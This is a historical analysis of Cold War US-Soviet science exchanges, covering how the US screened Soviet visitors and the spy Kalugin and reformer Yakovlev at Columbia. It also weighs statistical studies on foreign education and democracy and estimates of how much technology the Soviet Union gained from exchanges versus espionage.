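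The committee had been more positive in February 1958, when it found a "moderate net advantage" to the United States in the first twelve exchanges. It weighed American intelligence gains against Soviet gains in both intelligence and technology. The automation exchange came out well, for example, because American companies had shown their Soviet guests little, while the Americans saw about eleven Soviet sites that no American specialist had visited since the Second World War. The two verdicts cover different things, since the twelve exchanges included housing, mass catering and three exchanges with Poland. But the long research stays began only after 1958, and the extra time Soviet visitors spent in American laboratories may explain part of the change.

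Neither verdict was precise. The Intelligence Advisory Committee could list what the Americans had brought back, such as vaccine samples and details of Soviet electronics. But to estimate what the Soviet side had learned, it needed to see changes in Soviet practice, and so far it had found them only in farming.

McGrath's main argument was that science visits made the other exchanges possible, because the Soviet Union accepted tourism and the cultural parts of the general agreement mainly to get access to Western science. In four years, about 7,000 people from the two countries had taken part in more than 615 projects. Over 35,000 American tourists had visited the Soviet Union, and 1,200 Soviet tourists had visited the United States. The annual net-gain calculation did not count how these exchanges had opened a closed country.

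*Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, from 1961, gives some support to this view of Soviet motives. Only about 40 per cent of the exchanges planned for 1960 had taken place, and Rusk listed the Soviet preference for science and technology among the main reasons some kinds went better than others. But Wylie wanted to stop only the visits related to weapons. McGrath predicted retaliation that might end the exchanges almost entirely, and he had to show that Moscow would respond that way even to Wylie's narrower restriction. The lack of Soviet protests over security refusals in the young scholars' exchange is evidence against his prediction, although the many refusals on both sides for 1964-65 leave retaliation possible.

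McGrath also pointed out that almost any science can be related to war, which makes Wylie's line hard to draw. He accepted that Moscow picked its visitors for a purpose and sent them to study fields where it was behind, but he said the US government knew this and steered them towards basic science. That limits what a visitor sees, but it does not stop him from learning which published papers to trust, and McGrath had no answer to this part of Wylie's case. He did not claim that visiting scientists went home with changed minds. Like Wylie, he left that job mostly to performers, films and tourists. He also did not defend the decision to admit Popov or reveal what the committee had advised about him.

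### How screening worked, 1958-1963

McGrath's defence depended on the government's checks. A proposed visit usually went through these steps:

1. The State Department's exchange staff received the proposal from Moscow, an American host or another agency. The National Academy of Sciences' programme called for three months' notice, which left time for a review.
2. The staff asked the intelligence agencies' exchanges committee for advice. The CIA provided its chairman and secretary. The State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission were members, and the Commerce Department joined in July 1959 because it controlled exports of technical data.
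3. Members consulted specialists and estimated whether the United States would gain or lose. They could also suggest changes to the itinerary, or advise the department to insist on an equivalent visit to the Soviet Union.
4. The Defense Department gave its view of the risk to military security. In a September 1962 draft of the CIA's *Coordination and Exploitation of East-West Exchange Program* (1962), the CIA was to pass this on. From 1963 it went to the State Department as a separate opinion.
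5. The State Department weighed this advice against foreign policy and propaganda aims, then approved, refused, delayed or shortened the visit.

The committee's work stayed much the same as its name changed. According to the CIA's informal history, the United States Intelligence Board (USIB) took it over in spring 1959. In 1963 President Kennedy decided that the board had too many committees, so the government abolished this one and re-established it as an advisory group with the same members and duties.

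Minutes from February 1959 show that members of the USIB (1959) committee were concerned with what to ask for in return as much as with guarding secrets. They favoured an exchange on soil mechanics because Soviet specialists were ahead in some areas and the subject mattered for airfields and launching sites. They wanted full reciprocity for Soviet attendance at a conference on machine translation, where they expected the Americans to learn about syntax but little about machines. For a conference on electrically exploded wires, they decided to seek a return visit without insisting on one, and a member suggested asking to see part of the Lebedev Institute.

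The system was weaker once a visitor had arrived. The State and Justice departments disagreed over who should watch visitors, according to papers that Carey sent to the head of the CIA (*East-West Exchange Program*, 1958). The attorney general had refused to take on surveillance, and the CIA would not accept any responsibility for internal security. The State Department gave official delegations sponsors and interpreters who could report suspicious behaviour, but its exchanges chief called this merely an "alarm system". The department could not provide even that for people who came on private invitations or to privately run conferences. In 1962 Wylie complained that the police still did not watch Soviet scientists, so protection had to depend mostly on the decision to admit them and on their itineraries.

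### Five requests to see American computing

To show that the checks worked, McGrath described a run of Soviet requests from 1962:

| Soviet request | State Department's decision |
|---|---|
| The director of the Soviet Academy's Computing Center pressed New York University to take two scientists for two months | Held up for a review of reciprocity; still not approved when McGrath wrote |
| A student asked to attend a computer conference in Los Angeles | Refused |
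| A letter asked a University of Illinois professor about taking a "Yerevan scientific worker" for long study of computer technology | No action until a review of reciprocity |
| An embassy official asked IBM directly to let an education delegation visit its site at Rochester, New York | Refused; the department told the embassy to send such requests to it in future |
| An economist, M. M. Golansky, proposed a long tour to see how Americans used computers in economic planning | Cut to a short tour of some eastern university centres doing unclassified work |

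The department answered each request separately, but officials privately treated them as one campaign. Soviet negotiators had just refused to include an exchange of automation specialists in the 1962-63 agreement, and now seemed to be seeking the same knowledge without offering anything in return. The department responded quickly and consistently. Yet the only visitor McGrath reported as admitted was Golansky, who had a record of involvement with Soviet intelligence. The department apparently relied on his shortened itinerary to make the visit safe.

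McGrath chose this example himself and admitted that one success did not prove the system always worked. Three of the five approaches went straight to a university or a company, so officials relied on the American hosts to report them. Coriden had warned that hosts had their own motives, such as making a conference more attractive or showing off a factory to a Soviet acquaintance.

### Moscow's own conflict

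Coriden wrote soon after the January 1958 agreement, and as executive secretary of the exchanges committee he was partly judging his own work. In his account, Soviet officials first proposed simple swaps of delegations with loose itineraries, apparently hoping to choose their own stops in America while keeping Americans busy with banquets and guided tours. When the Americans resisted, the Soviets asked to send people to conferences and have them tour the country afterwards. They then proposed much longer stays, but dropped the idea for a time when the Americans named other fields. Their latest method was to agree to part of an American proposal at the last minute, when refusing would have wasted elaborate plans.

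Coriden cautioned that these moves looked clearer in the telling than they had at the time, and perhaps more deliberate than they were. The same caution applies to the computing requests of 1962, which may have been a campaign or may have come from several Soviet institutions that wanted to learn about the same valuable machines.

He also saw conflict within the Soviet government between officials who wanted Western technology and officials who wanted to protect secrets, so talks over an itinerary could last six months. Soviet delegations had to bring their own interpreters, and people who accepted foreign invitations without permission suffered for it. One scientist told an American interpreter that he had been summoned to Moscow, arrived without even a toothbrush, and learned there that he would leave the next morning for three weeks in the United States. This supports Wylie's claim that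 the state chose the visitors, but it fits less well with his claim that the state briefed them all carefully, since this man had one night to prepare.

Coriden could only infer this from outside, but he thought the security officials were in the stronger position. If so, the American demand for reciprocity could limit leakage as well as win access to Soviet laboratories. Soviet scientists who wanted to see an American laboratory first had to persuade their own security officials to open a Soviet one, and some of those visits never happened.

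## A spy and a reformer at Columbia University, 1958-1959

Soviet security officials guarded secrets from visiting Americans, but they also used the exchanges. Oleg Kalugin wrote in his memoir *Spymaster* (2009, first published in 1994) that eighteen Soviet students flew to New York in September 1958. Half were officers of the KGB or Soviet military intelligence, he wrote, and the other half could be counted on to cooperate. Kalugin, a 24-year-old KGB officer, went to Columbia University with another KGB officer, a military intelligence officer, and Alexander Yakovlev, a war veteran from the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

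Nearly thirty years later, Yakovlev played a leading part in creating glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness in Soviet public life. Supporters of exchanges have cited him ever since, though opponents could as easily cite Kalugin, the spy.

### Kalugin's year and the rocket fuel

The KGB gave Kalugin a cover story as a graduate of Leningrad University. He spent a month on its campus preparing the story and left with a degree. The New York Times later repeated it when it profiled him as "A Popular Russian". American officials had little military reason to refuse a journalism student.

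His orders were to learn about the country, make friends, act like an ordinary student and recruit nobody. He wrote for the student newspaper, saw more than a hundred films, won a seat on the student council and stayed with a farming family in Iowa. He was also convinced that some of the young Americans who kept dropping in on the Soviet students worked for the FBI.

The espionage came after term had ended. In August 1959 Kalugin was working at a Soviet exhibition in Manhattan, in the section on books and paintings. A Russian émigré who had seen him there stopped him on Broadway and complained that the Soviet Union was trying too hard to imitate America. The man, whom the KGB code-named Cook, was an engineer working on solid rocket fuel at Thiokol, a chemical company. Kalugin suggested that Cook share what he knew with Soviet scientists, and he agreed. Days later Kalugin and a senior KGB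 officer went to Cook's house in New Jersey. They left with a detailed description of the fuel, a CIA study of the Soviet chemical industry and a test tube of the fuel.

Some officials in Moscow suspected an FBI trap, but within about a month headquarters had decided that the material was "priceless". This is weak evidence of its value, because the agency was judging its own success and the account of its verdict comes from the memory of the officer it promoted. Because the fuel was secret, Cook's material still passes the counterfactual test better than anything Wylie could show that Popov had learned about lasers, but a KGB commendation doesn't show how much time the material saved Soviet engineers.

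Kalugin hardly needed to be a student to make contact with Cook, who approached him because he was a Soviet guide at a public exhibition and might well have approached another guide instead. Being a student was even a handicap, because Kalugin had no diplomatic immunity and Moscow insisted that he take along a colleague who did. The KGB also had plenty of other people in New York. Kalugin estimated that its officers made up more than a third of the 300 or so Soviets at the United Nations mission. But the exchange did put him in the city and gave him a year to practise his English, which Cook complimented.

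The case also counts against Wylie's proposal to keep out scientists in weapons-related fields and invite poets and athletes. A missile secret left the United States through a cultural exhibition, without any laboratory visit. Performers could also be KGB informants. When Kalugin slipped into a Bolshoi Ballet rehearsal in New York to interview the dancers, a leading ballerina who informed for the KGB reported him as an American provocateur.

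Kalugin's year at Columbia became more useful to him after he returned to New York in June 1960 as a Radio Moscow correspondent. His journalism course was part of his cover, and he looked up students he had known. A physics student in a nuclear research laboratory brought him unclassified papers of little value and then backed out, but the student's father, a businessman, ran messages for the KGB instead. Another student applied to the CIA at the KGB's urging, but the agency turned him down. A third went on to study nuclear physics in Chicago and passed on some information about his work.

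In five years in New York, Kalugin never found another source as good as Cook. He came to believe that the KGB's best agents were volunteers who walked into the Soviet embassy. If he was right, barring Soviet students would have deprived the KGB of some minor contacts and a training ground, but few of its best sources. But Kalugin worked in political intelligence, so his experience is a poor guide to the much larger Soviet effort to collect technology.

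### Did Columbia change Yakovlev?

*Alexander Yakovlev* (Fischer, 2018), a short tribute, makes the boldest claim for the exchange, that Yakovlev's scholarship "probably contributed more to ending the Cold War" than billions of dollars of American weapons. Fischer covers Yakovlev's year abroad and his job with Gorbachev but leaves out the quarter of a century between them.

Yale Richmond, who helped to organise the exchanges, had better evidence because he interviewed Yakovlev. His *Cultural Exchange and the Cold War*, published in American Diplomacy in 2013, used Yakovlev as an example of the Soviet scholars who saw the West and recognised that communism had failed them. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, said Yakovlev's views began to change during the stay and noted that he often returned to it in his later books. But by then he was a famous reformer looking back for the origins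 of his ideas, so he may have given the stay too much weight.

Yakovlev's words at the time were more modest. According to Kalugin, he told American reporters in 1959 that he had spent all his time over his books, and that he was now certain "the American and Soviet people can live in peace", which he had doubted before he came. This is the earliest sign of any change in him, but it concerns peace rather than the Soviet system, and it matched the official Soviet line on peaceful coexistence. Kalugin thought Yakovlev had answered like a diplomat, and remembered him as doctrinaire about capitalism but clearly impressed by what he had seen.

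The Washington Times (2016), reviewing a biography by the historian Richard Pipes, quotes Pipes on the "obsessive hostility to the United States" that Yakovlev retained after his return. His career then sped up, and in the 1960s he held top posts in the Soviet media. His hostility rules out any quick and open conversion, but it does not prove that he had learned nothing in New York, because such posts practically required it. Still, in the Harriman Institute's *The Reminiscences of Loren R. Graham*, Graham, an American historian of science who studied and taught at Columbia, counts Yakovlev among his friends from the Soviet period.

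Other experiences have at least as good a claim. The review lists three shocks:

- In 1945 Yakovlev saw a train taking freed Soviet prisoners of war to the labour camps as traitors.
- In 1956 Khrushchev exposed Stalin's crimes.
- In 1968 Yakovlev visited Prague at the time of the Soviet invasion and realised that people there did not like the Soviets.

Two of the three came before Columbia, and his interest in the United States probably did too. In October 1990 he told the American diplomat George Kennan that he had studied Soviet-American relations since graduate school at the Party's Academy of Social Sciences, according to the record published by the National Security Archive (1990). He had enrolled at the academy before he went to New York.

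Yakovlev's time in Canada is the most serious rival explanation. He lost his position in Moscow for criticizing Russian nationalism and served as ambassador in Ottawa from 1973 to 1983, according to Infoplease's *Yakovlev, Aleksandr Nikolayevich*. He lived in Canada about ten times as long as in New York, as a senior official with time to watch how a democracy worked, and he returned shortly before Gorbachev took power. Columbia may have prepared him to learn from Canada, but not enough is known about his life to separate the effects of the two stays.

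Yakovlev joined the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, in 1987, twenty-eight years after leaving New York. Even then his influence depended on Gorbachev, who had never been an exchange student in America. Columbia probably helped change Yakovlev's mind, but it did not give him the power to act on his new views.

Kalugin also eventually turned against the Soviet system, but Columbia had even less to do with it. He wrote that the poverty he saw in New York "actually strengthened my faith in Communism", although the freedom to talk to anyone about anything gave him "a brief twinge of doubt". His break began two decades later, when he tried to help Cook, who was by then in Moscow and in trouble with the KGB. The agency sent Kalugin into a kind of internal exile in Leningrad in 1980, and he publicly denounced the KGB ten years later. He later called the exchanges "a Trojan Horse in the Soviet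 Union" (quoted in Atkinson, *Does Soft Power Matter?*, 2010). His own year abroad is weak evidence for that claim, though he may have been right about other people.

### Two visitors out of two thousand

People remember Kalugin and Yakovlev for what they became, so their cases can't show how often a stay abroad produces a reformer. Anyone looking for foreign influences on a famous reformer like Yakovlev will find his time at Columbia. According to figures that Zhuk takes from Richmond, about 2,000 Soviet visitors came to the United States under the Inter-University Committee and IREX between 1958 and 1985. Estimating how often such visits produced reformers would require finding out what all of them did afterwards.

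Zhuk's own research is a step in that direction, because most of the people he studied never became famous. He counted almost 600 visits by Soviet specialists on the United States under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982. One participant, the historian Nikolai Bolkhovitinov, said all these visitors became leading experts on America at home. Moscow therefore gained specialists who knew its rival at first hand, though the heads of their institutes normally needed KGB approval or had KGB connections. Better-informed advisers may make a government less likely to misjudge its rival, but that is a smaller claim than the one people make for Yakovlev.

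The 1958 group also has no comparison group. The Party sent people it was already promoting, and Yakovlev worked for the Central Committee before he went. A fair test would compare him with officials of the same age and rank who stayed in Moscow, some of whom also became reformers.

Although this was only one group, it shows that a programme can admit a spy and a future reformer together. It also shows how badly a host can misjudge them. In the summer of 1959, an American evaluator would probably have considered the charming student councillor with the newspaper profile the year's success and dismissed the stiff Party official who stayed with his books.

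### Foreign students and democracy in the statistics

To look beyond individual stories, some research compares whole countries. In *Democracy and Foreign Education* (Spilimbergo, 2009), an economist at the International Monetary Fund asked whether countries became more democratic after their students had studied in democracies. He used UNESCO records, starting in 1950, of where each country's university students went. For each country, he averaged the democracy scores of the host countries, weighted by the number of students in each. If 60 per cent of a country's students abroad were in a place that scored 1 and 40 per cent in a place that scored 0.5, the average was 0.8.

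The basic equation appears in an earlier draft, *Foreign Students and Democracy* (Spilimbergo, 2006). Leaving out the control for education at home, it is:

D(t) = a × D(t−5) + b × S(t−5) + c × H(t−5) + country effect + period effect + error

D is the home country's democracy score, S is the number of students abroad as a share of the population, and H is the average democracy score of the host countries. The figures in brackets are years, so the equation predicts today's democracy score from conditions five years ago. The country effect accounts for factors that hardly change, such as religion or colonial history, and the period effect for worldwide trends.

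The number of students abroad (b) had no steady effect, but the hosts' democracy (c) usually had a positive one. Where students went seemed to matter more than how many went. In the appendix to the published article, Spilimbergo (2008) gives results for up to about 180 countries, and the size of the effect varies a great deal:

| Democracy index and method | Rise in home score when the hosts' average rises by 0.1 |
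|---|---|
| Polity index, main method | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Polity index, simpler fixed-effects method | 0.01 |
| Freedom House index, up to 1985 | 0.03 |
| Freedom House index, after 1985 | Less than 0.01, not distinguishable from zero |
| Freedom House index, total change from 1960 to 2000 | Less than 0.01, not distinguishable from zero |

Both indices run from 0 to 1, so even the larger estimates are modest. To reduce bias, the main method uses older values of each variable as stand-ins for recent ones. When Spilimbergo split the data at 1985, a standard check on those stand-ins failed in both halves, so the apparent fading of the effect is uncertain too. Over the long run, two other democracy indices did show a positive link, but it lost statistical significance once he controlled for education.

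The main worry is that cause and effect run the other way. Chilean students began moving to more democratic countries about five years before Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship ended, perhaps because they expected the change. Spilimbergo checked whether democracy at home predicted where students went five years later, and with two of his three indices it did not. This check cannot settle the matter because it doesn't test whether students choose where to study based on the democracy they expect at home.

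The data also do not show whether students returned home. About half of the foreign graduate students who finished in the United States in 1994-95 were still paying tax there in 1999, and students from China and India stayed most often. Some who returned home became dictators. Spilimbergo himself mentions Pol Pot, who had studied in France, and his list of leaders in power in 1990 includes Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, who had studied in Belgium.

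Atkinson studied human rights in nearly 160 countries, using annual data from 1980 to 2006. She compared countries that sent officers to American military schools with those that did not, and measured how many of each country's students attended American universities. Sending officers raised the likelihood of a good record on freedoms such as speech, religion and movement by 7.81 per cent. A high level of civilian study raised it by 2 per cent compared with a low level. Neither had a discernible effect on torture, killings, disappearances or political imprisonment.

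Atkinson thought officers had more effect because they mixed closely with their hosts, shared a profession with them, had to go home and already held some power. Her explanation is plausible, but it fits the timing poorly. The link with military exchanges was strongest after one year and only a third as strong after six, although returning officers should gain influence as they are promoted. A government that was already becoming less repressive, or moving closer to the United States, might both send officers and improve its record. Atkinson controlled for democracy, wealth, war and trade with the United States, but a general political thaw is harder to measure. The Soviet Union, her main historical example of successful exchange, had a worse record on these freedoms than her model predicted.

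Later work gives reasons for caution. American Diplomacy's *The Heineken Factor* (2011) praised Atkinson's evidence but concluded that "conclusive proof of impact remains elusive". VoxEU's *The Alma Mater effect* describes how a leader's foreign education can hurt relations with the host country, since affinity is different from allegiance. Yakovlev's hostility in the years after Columbia fits that pattern. Jack (2024), in *Are universities effective sources of soft power?*, asked why China and India were becoming less friendly to the West although they sent it the most students. A trend in two countries does not refute a statistical average, but it weakens the case that student numbers alone improve relations.

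A related finding, about migrant workers rather than students, has also done badly in replication. It held that emigration to the West helped spread democracy in a former Soviet republic. FORRT's *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy*, an entry in a database of replications, records a 2022 attempt that found no statistically significant effect.

### From democracy to safe practice

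None of these studies measured how anyone handled a dangerous technology, so any lesson for safety norms is an analogy. Atkinson suggested that other researchers could study how nuclear physicists pass on ideas about the use of weapons, but she did not test this herself.

In one way, safety norms should spread more easily than democracy because, like shared methods in medicine, they don't have to threaten a government. Atkinson explained her split result similarly, suggesting that returning visitors may have pushed for freer speech and movement because these demands alarmed rulers less than accusations of torture did. By the same reasoning, a safety norm that delays a weapon or an important AI system would meet much more resistance than one that only prevents accidents.

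Spilimbergo's result suggests that what hosts do matters more than how many visitors they take. If this also holds for laboratories, visiting researchers may take careful habits home if their hosts have them, and otherwise may learn only how to get results faster. A host country that wants to spread safety norms would then have to establish them in its own laboratories first.

Visiting researchers meet some of Atkinson's conditions well, since they work closely with people in their own profession. They often fail to meet another, which is to return home to a position of influence. Soviet exchange visitors nearly always went back, but Atkinson reports that only 26,000 of the about 80,000 Chinese students and scholars who came to the United States between 1979 and 1989 had returned, and the returnees often had no place in politics.

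## How much technology the Soviet Union gained through exchanges

Soviet exchange visitors took home what they learned in American laboratories, and by 1982 many American officials thought this was a serious loss. Détente had ended, and the American lead in some weapons was shrinking, which intelligence officials blamed on Soviet use of Western technology. Universities were arguing with the State Department over limits on a visiting robotics specialist, and in August the Pentagon forced nearly 150 papers out of an engineering conference in San Diego days before it opened.

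The American academies of science and engineering set up a panel to find out whether open science was to blame for the technology the Soviet Union had gained. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, chaired it. According to his 1983 article about the panel's work, *What price security?*, six of the 19 members were current or former university presidents. The presidents had an interest in keeping research open, but a former under secretary of defense and a former director of the National Security Agency, who were also members, agreed to the same conclusions.

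### What the six members with top clearance found

Everyone on the panel was cleared to see secret material. Six members with the highest clearance, including James Killian, Eisenhower's former science adviser, also met intelligence officials on 5 May and 21 June 1982. They reported to the panel in a classified memorandum and published an unclassified version, *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel to the Panel on Scientific Communication* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982).

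The full panel had to ask how open scientific communication affects national security, but the six considered only its effects so far. The only benefit they counted was American intelligence, so they left out any gains for American science or goodwill, which were hard to judge in any case. William Carey, in *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, reviewed a 1986 evaluation of the main science agreement of the détente years and thought the agreement's results could be seen as either a partial success or a partial failure.

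The six found that the Soviet Union had taken a great deal of militarily useful American technology, but that universities and open scientific communication had so far been only "a very small part of this problem". The larger losses came from espionage, illegal trade, and buyers in other countries who passed equipment on to Moscow. Every militarily important loss that officials had traced came from outside universities and open science.

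The memorandum also endorsed a senior intelligence official's public estimate that Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in acquiring about 70 per cent of the militarily useful technology obtained from the West. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and from publications that other Soviet organisations collected. Scientists and students on exchanges directly accounted for a very small percentage.

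The 70 per cent figure is based on who collected the technology, not how they got it. It could include technology collected by a KGB officer on an exchange or by a scientist the KGB had briefed, so it does not rule out a larger role for exchange visitors. The six also gave no calculation for it. Their evidence from traced losses was better, although they admitted that the intelligence agencies had concentrated on the bigger channels and not closely examined open communication.

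Exchange visitors were the exception. The intelligence agencies' exchanges committee, COMEX, had been reviewing them since the mid-1950s. After more than 25 years of reviews, the agencies could show the six only a few losses of direct military importance.

A later report from the National Academies was consistent with this. It listed espionage, illegal diversion of goods and legal sales, but not exchanges, as the three main ways the Soviet Union acquired technology.

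The full panel was less satisfied with the evidence, and complained in *Improving the Current System*, a chapter of its National Academies report, that it could not find adequate information on what the country had lost. The agencies had not even kept good figures on how many exchange visits they had disallowed. "A very small part" was therefore the judgement of six well-informed people, and nobody had the data to measure the actual share.

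The six thought more information flowed to the Soviet Union than came back, which they expected because the United States was ahead in most fields. The imbalance was smaller among senior specialists than among less skilled participants. American participants had also brought home significant intelligence on Soviet military technology.

### A hundred proposed visits

The memorandum gave rough screening rates for COMEX. For every 100 proposed programmes, they work out like this:

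| Result of screening | Programmes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| COMEX expected no significant problem and held no formal review | 93 |
| COMEX held a formal review | 7 |
| Of those 7, significant risk of technology transfer | 2 or 3 |
| Of those 7, "some" concern | 3 or 4 |

When the government had a concern about a visit, it usually suggested a change to the programme or itinerary, and the visit went ahead. Based on these figures, it stopped at most one or two visits in a hundred.

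The CIA gave a much more alarming figure in an April 1982 report, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). The agency said that in each of the previous two years, more than a third of the roughly 50 proposals under IREX's programme for graduate students and young faculty had been "completely unacceptable" because of what the United States might lose, and that many others needed changes.

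The two figures may both be right, because they cover different groups. Several thousand Soviet citizens came to the United States each year on some kind of exchange, and many did not spend months working in a laboratory as IREX's scientists did. A third of 50 proposals is about 17. If COMEX found a significant problem in 2.3 per cent of all programmes, it must have screened more than 700 a year for its total to include those 17. That is plausible, but the rate among long research stays would then be much higher than the overall rate.

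The IREX figure was also far above the State Department's refusal rate for the same programme in 1969-75, which was about 7 per cent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an unacceptable proposal did not always mean a refused nominee; the Soviet side could sometimes offer a different project. Still, Moscow was asking for more sensitive subjects or Washington had become stricter, and probably both.

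Wallerstein wrote in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* that the Carter administration found the intelligence agencies poorly equipped to weigh the costs and benefits of admitting scientific visitors. In 1981 the government put COMEX inside a new committee on technology transfer. The Corson panel still thought the agencies had too few people who could compare American and Soviet abilities in a given field, and noted that an official in doubt would find it safest to refuse.

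The losses were small in exchanges that were screened, so they don't show how much unscreened exchanges would have leaked. The six attributed the good record partly to COMEX, which had kept some visitors away from sensitive work and changed the plans of others. Some visitors already escaped most checks. Privately sponsored exchanges were growing, and the government had little control over them. East Europeans did not face the travel limits that applied to Soviet visitors, and where no government money was involved, any restriction depended heavily on the host university's cooperation.

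### Visitors with a second job

Many of the visitors had orders from Soviet intelligence. The six reported that scientific visitors were significantly more likely to have intelligence tasks than exchange visitors in general, and that American officials had identified a substantial number of visitors with such tasks in IREX's programme for young scholars. According to remarks by John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984), Soviet scientists travelling to the West received a briefing on what the intelligence services wanted and had to judge whether their Western colleagues might make good agents.

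This supports Amos Wylie's claim, twenty years earlier, that Americans should assume every Soviet scientist had an assignment. But having an assignment is different from bringing home something useful. Deutch and colleagues listed the abuses that intelligence officials had shown them, in rising order of severity:

1. A visitor's technical work went beyond the agreed field.
2. A visitor could not account for much of the time, or spent too long in the library on unrelated subjects.
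3. A visitor tried to get around the limits on the itinerary.
4. A visitor broke the law, for instance by leaving material at a secret "drop" or trying to look inside a secure container.

Anyone caught doing the fourth was working as a spy. The second is much weaker evidence, because researchers often read outside their subject and keep odd hours. The six remarked that by this standard most Americans would look suspicious on their own campuses. They found the episodes disturbing but had seen no significant consequences from them. They also criticised some American scientists for ignoring security altogether and for filing reports on their visitors late or not at all, even when a government contract required them.

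Critics most often cited the case of Sergei Gubin, who came from a Moscow institute known for training military researchers. According to the Heritage Foundation, in 1977 he studied fuel-air explosives at the University of Michigan under a professor who advised the US Navy on them. These weapons spread a cloud of fuel through the air and then detonate it. In an April 1982 report, the CIA described what was apparently the same visit, without naming Gubin, and judged that he "almost certainly" went home to work on related weapons. By 1984, Air & Space Forces Magazine was reporting that Soviet development and testing of these weapons had increased markedly after his return.

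The story began as a prediction about Gubin's job, but later versions implied that his visit had led to a weapons programme. None of the three accounts names anything he learned, and the case against Yuri Popov, a laser physicist who visited in 1962, had the same weakness. Heritage wrote that Gubin "continued" this work at home, so he may have been a specialist before he came. A government that sends someone to study a weapon has probably already decided to develop it, and the testing might have increased without his visit.

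But the visit looks like a failure of screening. A reviewer who knew the subject and the professor's Navy work should have stopped it or moved him to another project. The six began meeting with intelligence officials only weeks after the CIA published the case, and they still found it hard to get evidence that any visitor had caused a significant loss that benefited an identifiable Soviet weapon. They called the search a "needle in the haystack" problem. A useful idea that an engineer brings home may pass through several institutes before it reaches a weapon, and by then its origin may be impossible to trace.

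### What the Soviet files showed

Better evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. In 1981 and 1982 he gave France thousands of documents about the KGB's collection of Western science and technology, which France shared with the United States.

In September 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense published *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a detailed account of the Soviet effort. It did not mention Farewell, but according to the New York Times' *U.S. Says Soviet Copies Some* (1985), it rested largely on internal Soviet documents. Documents he had supplied were probably among them. Deutch and colleagues had written in 1982 that they had seen no meaningful data on how Moscow moved foreign technology into military use. If so, nobody had shown them the Farewell material on that subject.

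According to the Pentagon, weapons designers in twelve Soviet industries requested particular Western documents and equipment. The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, approved the requests, funded them and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence or other organisations. The industries then reported each year on what they had received and how much research it had saved them.

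The Soviet Academy of Sciences and the state committees for science and for foreign economic relations collected technology mainly in the open. Together, these three organisations met about 20 per cent of the requests that collectors fully satisfied, but only about 5 per cent of those the Soviet side considered most significant. The intelligence services and their East European partners were involved in about 90 per cent of the most significant ones.

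Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors fully satisfied just over 3,500 requests, of which 5 to 10 per cent, or about 175 to 350, were in the top group. Five per cent of that group is only roughly 9 to 18 acquisitions worldwide in five years. They included information on composite materials for missiles and acoustic data for submarine sonar, so a few may have mattered a great deal.

This figure does not measure the exchanges' share. It includes what the three organisations collected at business meetings and conferences unrelated to exchanges. KGB officers also sometimes posed as exchange scholars, and the figure omits what they brought back because the Soviet files would have credited it to the KGB. But about three-quarters of the most significant items were probably classified, export-controlled or under some other government restriction, and a visitor to an open university laboratory would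 rarely have come across them.

The Pentagon's evidence on universities concerned what the Soviet side wanted. The number of American universities on its lists rose from about 20 to more than 60 between the late 1970s and the early 1980s. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ranked 71st among American defence contractors by contract value, but 13th by how often Soviet requests named it. Most requests to universities were for applied technology and engineering, such as metal alloys and aerodynamics, rather than basic research.

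The analysts also compared the requests with the backgrounds of visiting Soviet-bloc scientists and found a rough match at several universities. They admitted that they had "little data" showing that anyone had told particular visitors to collect information for military projects. Some match would appear even without such instructions, because scientists want to visit the departments strongest in their own subject. This admission and the 5 per cent figure are more believable because the Pentagon was arguing for tighter controls.

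### How much was the technology worth?

In 1984, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported American officials' estimate to Congress that Western technology had saved Moscow far more than $100 billion in military research and development.

The Soviet figures were much smaller. The twelve industries reported saving 1.4 billion roubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980, or about $2.2 billion at the Pentagon's conversion rate. The American estimate apparently covered a longer period, and the Soviet one left out capital costs, but it is hard to see how these differences could account for a gap of more than forty times. Soviet managers had a reason to exaggerate their savings, although the Pentagon thought the figures were conservative.

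Individual cases are more useful for comparing exchanges with espionage. Soviet designers estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years in developing a new aircraft radar. The Pentagon put the labour saved at more than a thousand man-years of research. It also listed about eight scientific conferences, on subjects such as radar and optics, where the KGB and military intelligence had collected useful information. Together, the conferences saved about 100 man-years, roughly a tenth as much as the F-18 documents.

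Nobody made a similar estimate for exchange visitors. A visitor who stays for months can learn more than someone who attends a conference, so the conference figure is only a loose guide to what a long visit was worth.

### Why Soviet factories could not use everything

Arthur Alexander of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often worked for the American military, wrote a background study for the Corson panel, *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (1982). He argued that Soviet weapons designers had little use for new science. Suppliers were unreliable, so designers preferred parts they already knew they could get. Official handbooks limited their choice of technology, and the armed forces insisted on delivery once a design bureau had agreed to a project, so trying something new was risky and brought designers little reward.

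Alexander divided scientific information into four kinds:

- **Theory:** Soviet scientists were often as good as Western ones, so they had less to gain.
- **Knowledge of the field:** learning who was working on what, and which approaches had failed, helped most when a country was behind.
- **Know-how:** this was often the missing piece, and passing it on took personal contact and effort from both sides.
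- **Equipment:** the Soviet Union had great trouble making good laboratory instruments, but to use a Western one it first had to get it across the border.

Long visits were best suited to acquiring know-how and knowledge of the field. Without know-how, copying was slow. Soviet engineers ordered to copy an American bomber, or later an American computer chip, usually needed years, and complained that the work had set their own science back by nearly as long. Alexander pointed out that this complaint was convenient for people who disliked being compared with Americans.

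Attention from abroad could also help a Soviet scientist without transferring any technical knowledge. Leonid Rudakov, a Soviet fusion physicist, told an American colleague that his funding became secure after an American magazine mentioned him in an article on beam weapons. Soviet officials had doubted his programme until they saw that Americans took it seriously.

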